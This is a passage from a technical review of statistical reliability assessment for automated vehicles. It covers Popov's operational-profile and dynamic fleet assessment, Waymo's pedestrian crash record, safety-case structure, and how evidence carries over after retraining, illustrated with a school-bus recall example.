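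If the shares stay fixed at their original values, the same 500 miles lower the estimate to about 0.0020. Popov's result therefore depends on whether the test miles predict how people will use the vehicle. Miles driven for paying customers in the city where the service will continue do predict this, so the higher estimate corrects an overly optimistic profile. If engineers sent the cars into difficult conditions on purpose, the miles are good evidence about crashes in those conditions but not about how often the conditions occur. A developer who updated the profile with those miles would make the vehicle look worse only because the engineers had sensibly tested it in difficult conditions.

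Popov also compares his method with conservative Bayesian inference, which he finds too optimistic. After the 500 clean miles, his method gives a 36% chance that the crash probability is at most 0.002, while his figure for conservative inference is 54%. But he calculated the 54% incorrectly. His prior gives a 41% chance that the crash probability is below 0.002 and a 3% chance that it is below 0.001, but the calculation uses 41% for 0.001. The corrected conservative figure is 41%. This is still above 36%, so his objection holds, but the gap is 5 percentage points instead of 18. The same mistake makes his conservative result for 0.003 higher than the result from his full prior, which should be impossible for a worst case.

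Popov is right to object that pooling assumes a clean mile in one condition counts as a clean mile in all of them, which is hard to defend for a motorway and a crowded crossing. His own method assumes that a clean mile in one condition is no evidence about the others. This is also too extreme, because a detector that misses people in wheelchairs may miss them in both sunshine and rain. Popov accepts that the conditions may be related and leaves a method for estimating the relationship to future work. He also accepts that a large fleet may have a stable average profile, in which case pooling does less harm.

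Waymo's record is closer to that favourable case than to Popov's five test cars, because customers mostly decide where its vehicles go. Its pooled crash rates are therefore reasonable evidence for the same service in the same cities, but much weaker evidence for a new city or for snow. The miles also come from several generations of software and hardware, so the rates do not measure the safety of any one version.

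### From the vehicle to one component

Waymo's vehicles had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. The implications for pedestrian detection depend on how often the vehicles had to brake for someone. If this happened once every 100 miles, as in the fault-tree example, the fleet had about 2.7 million such encounters, and 7 crashes give a 95% upper bound of about 5 injury crashes per million encounters.

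To turn this into a bound for a component, the developer needs to know how often its failure leads to an injury:

failure probability of the component ≤ bound on injury crashes per encounter / probability of an injury crash when the component fails

If every failure of the whole perception system injured a pedestrian, perception could fail in at most 5 of a million encounters. If half of the pedestrians got out of the way in time, it could fail in up to 10. The bound is much weaker for a single camera-based detector. If lidar and the other sensors prevent 999 of every 1,000 injuries that the detector's misses would otherwise cause, it could miss about 1 pedestrian in 200 without changing the crash record.

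This matters when the developer changes the vehicle around the detector, for example by removing the lidar to save money or selling the camera system for use in another car. Hundreds of millions of safe miles would be no evidence that the detector works well enough alone. Remote assistance raises a similar difficulty. People in a control centre can advise Waymo's vehicles in confusing situations, so the crash rate measures the vehicles together with this help.

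Crash counts also do not show which component was at fault. Some of the 7 pedestrians may have run out from behind a parked car too late for any driver to stop, and in other cases the planner may have reacted badly to a pedestrian the sensors had detected. Seven crashes are far too few to break down by weather, lighting and type of road.

Recordings from the same miles are much more useful for this purpose, because the developer can check the camera-based detector against the lidar or later frames and count its misses even when nobody was in danger. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 over 2.7 million encounters would produce about 270 misses, enough to estimate the rate to within about 12% at 95% confidence if the misses are independent. The count would still leave out pedestrians whom every sensor missed, unless the vehicle hit them or someone reported a near miss.

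## Keeping the reliability claim valid after release

A count of a detector's misses on the road describes one version of the detector under one operational profile, so the developer has to update it whenever either changes. An assessor also needs to know which claim the count supports and under what assumptions, and a safety case sets out both.

### From test results to the top claim

Salay and colleagues argue that each step from one numerical claim to the next in a safety case should be a deduction, such as adding or multiplying bounds, and that only the lowest-level claims should generalise from test results. A reader can then trace how a worse test result changes the number in the top-level claim.

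The hypothetical pedestrian example from the fault tree, with its separate allowance for shared causes, could enter a safety case like this:

- **Top claim:** in the wet city, the vehicle hits a crossing pedestrian at most once in 10 million miles.
- **Perception claim:** perception misses at most 5 pedestrians per million encounters, with 95% confidence.
- **Component claims:** the camera detector and the lidar detector each miss at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and shared causes blind both in at most 4 encounters per million. Each of these three bounds has 98.5% confidence.

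The three doubts of 1.5% add up to at most 4.5%, so the perception claim holds with at least 95.5% confidence. For the camera detector, the evidence is 4,200 encounters without a miss. That evidence needs its own side-claims:

| Side-claim | Evidence | Warning sign after release |
|---|---|---|
| The encounters match the wet city's mix of conditions | Fleet logs and weather records | A wetter winter or a new district |
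| The encounters are independent | One result per pedestrian, from many days and places | Misses that cluster on a few streets |
| The labels are right | Lidar checks and a second annotator | Misses that only a later audit finds |
| The tested version is the one on the road | Software records | Any retraining |

Doubt about a side-claim also lowers confidence in the perception claim. If the assessor sees a 5% chance that the mix of conditions is wrong, the guaranteed confidence in the perception claim falls to about 90%. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that their template does not yet treat confidence systematically.

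Assessors need not fully accept or reject the assumption that tests are statistically independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive conservative bounds that include the assessor's doubts about this assumption. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes the same conservative approach.

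### Which requirement the evidence could serve

The standards and approval rules allow profile-based evidence but do not prescribe it in this form. The right-hand column marks which links are interpretations rather than statements in the documents.

| Evidence | Requirement, and what its text covers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of operating time in a situation | ISO 26262: exposure classes by share of time | Taking the share from fleet logs |
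| Chance that a behaviour occurs where it can do harm | ISO 21448: an informative annex uses this probability | Taking it from an operational profile |
| Failure-free demands in the profile's proportions | ISO 21448: a validation target that the developer sets | Stating the target as a bound per demand |
| Miss rate in each condition, with a bound | ISO/PAS 8800: metrics, thresholds and data distributions | Weighting the rates by share of use |
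| Misses counted in service | UL 4600: an indicator with a threshold, tied to a claim | Choosing misses per demand as the indicator |
| Human crash rate weighted by the ADS's profile | UN rules: a competent and careful driver; proposed guidance asks for suitable data processing | Weighting by operating condition |
| Failures and exposure from the fleet | UN rules: monitoring and reporting in service | Reporting them separately for each condition |

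A reliability claim stops being valid when the developer retrains the detector, the mix of operating conditions changes, or the vehicle encounters a condition that nobody listed.

### When the developer retrains the detector

Most of the argument by Salay and colleagues still holds after the developer retrains the detector. The detector does not normally affect how often the vehicle approaches a stopped car or how often streets are crowded. The developer only has to measure the miss rates again, and can reuse the test images to do so.

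This saves work, but the calculation treats missed frames as independent, and a retrained detector might miss the same share of frames in longer consecutive runs. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unreliable version will pass by chance. If 20 candidate versions are all slightly too unreliable, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer should therefore test the chosen version once more, on images that were not used to choose it.

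The old version's record is still evidence about the new version, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give it. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, a record of past use counts only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, argue that one could reasonably call this too strict, since small changes rarely ruin a system.

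Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, ask the assessor for two statements:

- with probability 1 − α, the old version's failure probability is at most p_A
- with probability c, the new version is no worse than the old one

They then find the worst expected failure probability for the new version that fits both. Before any tests, and if c is greater than α, this is

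1 − (c − α)(1 − p_A)

The probability that both statements are true is at least c − α, and if they are, the new version's failure probability is at most p_A. Otherwise, the new version could, at worst, fail every time. With p_A at 1 in 10,000, α at 1% and c at 90%, the upper bound on its overall failure probability is 11%, which is too high to be useful.

A version that always fails would fail its first test, so even a short run without failures helps a lot. The table applies their formula for failure-free tests to the same hypothetical detector. The last column shows the results without the old record, assuming every failure probability is equally plausible before testing.

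| Tests passed by the new version | Expected misses per 10,000, c = 90% | Expected misses per 10,000, c = 50% | Without the old record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,101 | 5,100 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 30 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.04 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

After 1,000 tests, the old record cuts the expected miss rate from 10 in 10,000 to 1.4. But the first two results can never fall below 1 in 10,000, because the worst case gives no weight to any lower rate, and no test can raise a weight of zero. Carrying evidence over is therefore most useful in the first few thousand tests. (These are expected values, which are weaker than confidence bounds, and the last column is not a worst case.)

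The lower limit no longer applies if it is possible that neither version ever fails. In an example by Littlewood and colleagues, 50% confidence that the old system never fails lowers the result after 10,000 tests from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 27,000. That confidence can be reasonable for simple reactor shutdown software, but it is indefensible for a pedestrian detector.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic to reuse the assessor's whole distribution for the old version's failure probability as the starting point for the new version, even when the new version is certainly no worse. In an example where the old system's expected failure probability is about 1 in 1,000, this method gives 0.9 in 100,000 for the new system after 100,000 failure-free tests, but the true worst case is 2.6 in 100,000. The worst case is higher because the old version might have been terrible and the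 new one only just good enough to pass the tests.

### How much the old record can prove

The value of c needs its own evidence. Salako and colleagues suggest estimating it from how often similar changes have made a system worse. If 19 of a developer's last 20 retrainings did no harm, the same rule of adding one success and one failure gives c = 20/22, or 91%. The case for a high c is stronger when engineers add an independent safety monitor, because the new system should then fail only on demands where the old one also failed. Retraining doesn't provide this assurance, because a network can lose an ability it had before.

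More evidence about the old version can even *reduce* confidence in the new one. Salako and colleagues give an example of a vehicle that moves between cities, and their formula applies equally to a change of version. The assessor wants to claim at most one death per 100 million miles, is 90% confident that each version is 100 times better than that, and is 95% confident that the new one is no worse. Their formula gives these results before the new version has driven at all:

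| Miles without a death, old version | Confidence in the claim for the new version |
|---|---|
| 75.5 million | 92.0% |
| 460 million | 94.1% |
| 10 billion | 86.2% |
| 100 billion | 0.08% |

After 460 million clean miles by the old version, the new version needs about 17 million clean miles of its own to reach 95%, compared with 75.5 million if the assessor ignored the old version. Beyond 460 million, additional old miles increase the number the new version needs. This happens because the assessor's 5% doubt includes the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one just misses the target. A longer clean record makes a nearly perfect old version more plausible, which also makes this combination more plausible.

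Few assessors would believe the last row. Those who doubt it also believe that a retrained version of an excellent system is unlikely to be poor, and they have to state and justify that belief before they can use it to improve the result.

### When the mix of conditions changes

According to Salako and colleagues, a move to an easier environment needs no new tests if the demands within each condition stay the same and the conditions that cause more failures made up a larger share of the old environment than of the new one. A bound from a wet city would then hold in a dry city. For a move from the dry city to the wet one, the developer has to recalculate the bound with the new shares.

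The developer detects changes by comparing recent fleet logs with the operational profile in the safety case. A cumulative estimate reacts too slowly. If 1% of the first million pedestrians appeared in heavy rain at night and 1.8% of the next 100,000 did, the cumulative estimate rises only to 1.07%. An estimate from the last 100,000 alone shows the change at once, but a single stormy week can produce the same jump.

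The share of driving done in each condition does not reveal changes within a condition, such as a new kind of scooter appearing on clear days. A rise in low-confidence detections, or in detected objects that vanish between frames, can give an early warning of such changes. Neither measures the failure rate, so someone still has to label a sample of the data to estimate it.

Conditions outside the ODD are harder to count because the vehicle has to recognise them first. For example, a fleet whose ODD excludes fog might still drive 1,000 of every million miles in fog. If its fog detector recognises 95% of those miles and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, it reports 10,940 foggy miles, of which only 950 are real. It records the remaining 50 foggy miles as ordinary weather, so any accident on them would count against the wrong condition. Popov would treat "outside the ODD" as one more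 operating condition, but leaves errors in recognising it to future work.

### Testing a new version in the background

A candidate detector in shadow mode meets the fleet's real operational profile while the released version drives.

The analysis that takes the least work covers only pedestrians on whom the two versions disagree. Suppose that in 100,000 encounters the released version misses 10 pedestrians and the candidate misses 8, with 5 in common. Reviewers would see the 5 pedestrians that only the released version missed and the 3 that only the candidate missed, but not the 5 that both missed. A 5-to-3 split could easily be due to chance, so it adds little confidence that the candidate is no worse.

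For a planner, shadow mode is only an open-loop test, because the candidate's decisions don't move the vehicle.

### Counting misses that the vehicle does not notice

A vehicle cannot log a pedestrian it never detected, so the developer needs to check the scene again using the lidar, later frames or labels that people assign to a random sample of recordings.

If this second look finds a share d of all misses, the failure-free bound at 95% confidence becomes

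p ≤ 3 / (n · d)

With 30,000 encounters and d at 80%, a record with no known misses supports a bound of 1.25 in 10,000 instead of 1.

Two separate checks can help to estimate d. If a check against lidar finds 60 misses and a check against later frames finds 50, with 30 found by both, then the second check found half of the misses that the first did. If it also found half of all misses, there were 100. The two checks together found 80, so 20 were found by neither. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in much the same way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many were caught both times.

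The estimate is too low when both checks fail on the same people, so random human audits and reports from outside the company are still necessary. Popov's method assumes that the fleet records every accident and condition correctly, which is easier to accept for crashes than for misses.

### Setting a threshold

An indicator of the kind that UL 4600 describes needs a threshold that separates bad luck from a broken claim. At the limit of 1 miss in 10,000, a fleet with 50,000 encounters a week would have 5 misses in an average week. The developer might investigate at 10 or more:

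| True miss rate | Average misses per week | Chance of an alarm in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| Half the limit | 2.5 | 0.03% |
| At the limit | 5 | 3% |
| Twice the limit | 10 | 54% |
| Three times the limit | 15 | 93% |

An alarm on the total number of misses works for a general decline. But if the detector suddenly starts failing every time in a condition that makes up 1 in 50,000 encounters, the total rises by only one miss a week, and the alarm will probably stay silent for a long time. Rare conditions with severe consequences need their own indicators.

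The developer also has to decide whether the fleet can safely keep driving until the next review. This decision requires a worst-case probability that the software will run without failure in the future, which Salako (2025) derives in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

### Popov's dynamic assessment

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation review safety periodically, often after a year or more. Popov considers this too slow for automated vehicles and proposes a continuous calculation, which he calls dynamic safety assessment:

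1. Each car records its miles and accidents in each operating condition and sends them to the company.
2. The company adds up the whole fleet's records and updates the accident rate for each condition.
3. It sends these rates back to the cars.
4. Each car weights the fleet's rates by its *own* shares of use.

If the starting belief for a condition is worth a accidents and b clean miles, then r accidents in N further miles give an expected rate of

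(a + r) / (a + b + N)

The values of r and N come from the whole fleet because a single car gathers evidence too slowly. Each car supplies its own operational profile, since the fleet average may not match how any particular car is driven. The messages would be a few kilobytes each, sent at most once a minute.

Popov tests this on the invented fleet of five cars that drive 100 miles each and shows the results as curves. The expected accident rates per mile below follow from his counts, first with no accidents and then with two in car 3, one each in conditions 1 and 2.

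| | Before | No accidents: own data | No accidents: fleet data | Two accidents: own data | Two accidents: fleet data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.0023 | 0.0021 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 0.0022 |
| Car 3 | 0.0023 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 | 0.0040 | 0.0034 |
| Fleet average | 0.0023 | | 0.0025 | | 0.0032 |

Car 3 has a higher rate than car 1 even without an accident, because it drove 45 miles in the most dangerous condition and car 1 drove only 7. If the safety claim were 0.0025 per mile, the fleet average of 0.00245 would just meet it and car 3 would not. Popov singles out car 3, but car 5 drove just as many miles in that condition and has almost the same rate.

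He also warns that averages can hide bad results, and writes that the fleet's estimates for conditions 1 and 2 look better than at the start even after an accident in each. But by his formulas the expected rates rise, from 0.0066 to 0.0070 for condition 1 and from 0.0025 to 0.0032 for condition 2. The warning is still sound, because Car 3's data alone would give a rate of 0.0087 for condition 1, higher than the fleet's 0.0070.

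For a robotaxi company that dispatches its cars centrally, individual profiles matter less, and a city or district would be a more useful unit than a car. The method could also count missed pedestrians instead of accidents, which would give it far more data. Software updates are a bigger problem because the formula keeps adding miles as if the system had not changed. After retraining, the old counts apply to the old version, and the company needs an argument like the one by Littlewood and colleagues before it can use them for the new version.

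### School buses and other rare conditions

In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall over how its robotaxis behaved around stopped school buses. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped bus rarely hits anyone, so fleet crash rates are a poor way to detect this failure. Testing based on an operational profile could also miss it if the bus is classified as "large vehicle, daytime". The detector may identify the bus correctly while the planner fails to respond to its stop signals.

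A hypothetical fleet drives 4 million miles a week, meets a stopped school bus every 2,000 miles in term time, and wrongly passes 1 in 200. That makes 2,000 encounters and 10 violations a week. If 1 violation in 10,000 injures a child, one such injury would appear in the crash record in about 19 years of term time. A car that doesn't recognise a violation can't report it, so the count would have to come from cameras on the buses, the police or passers-by.

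A recall shows that a company has changed its software, but not that the change works. If violations fell from an average of 10 a week to 5 in the first week after an update, the drop could be luck, since a week with 5 or fewer would occur about 7% of the time without any improvement. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below the old 1 in 200 would take about 600 encounters without a violation, which is less than two school days. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such encounters, or 15 school weeks. An update released at the start of the summer holidays would collect almost no evidence until autumn.

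Popov notes that Waymo had earlier voluntarily recalled its entire fleet after a robotaxi had an accident in Phoenix. He would prefer to warn only the cars whose use invalidates the safety claim. That makes sense when the software is adequate and some cars drive in harder conditions, but a weakness that every copy of the software shares needs to be fixed in every car, including those that rarely pass a school.

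Before release, the safety case should specify how the company will respond to a warning. Popov recalls that the risk assessment for the Fukushima nuclear plant covered tsunamis but classed extreme ones as too unlikely to justify a very high sea wall. The regulator discovered the error shortly before the 2011 earthquake, and the operator did not hurry to correct it. A rule could keep the robotaxis away from schools at the start and end of the school day as soon as violations exceed the threshold. This would protect children immediately, but it would cut off the encounters needed to test the update, so the company would have to collect them with safety drivers or on a closed track.
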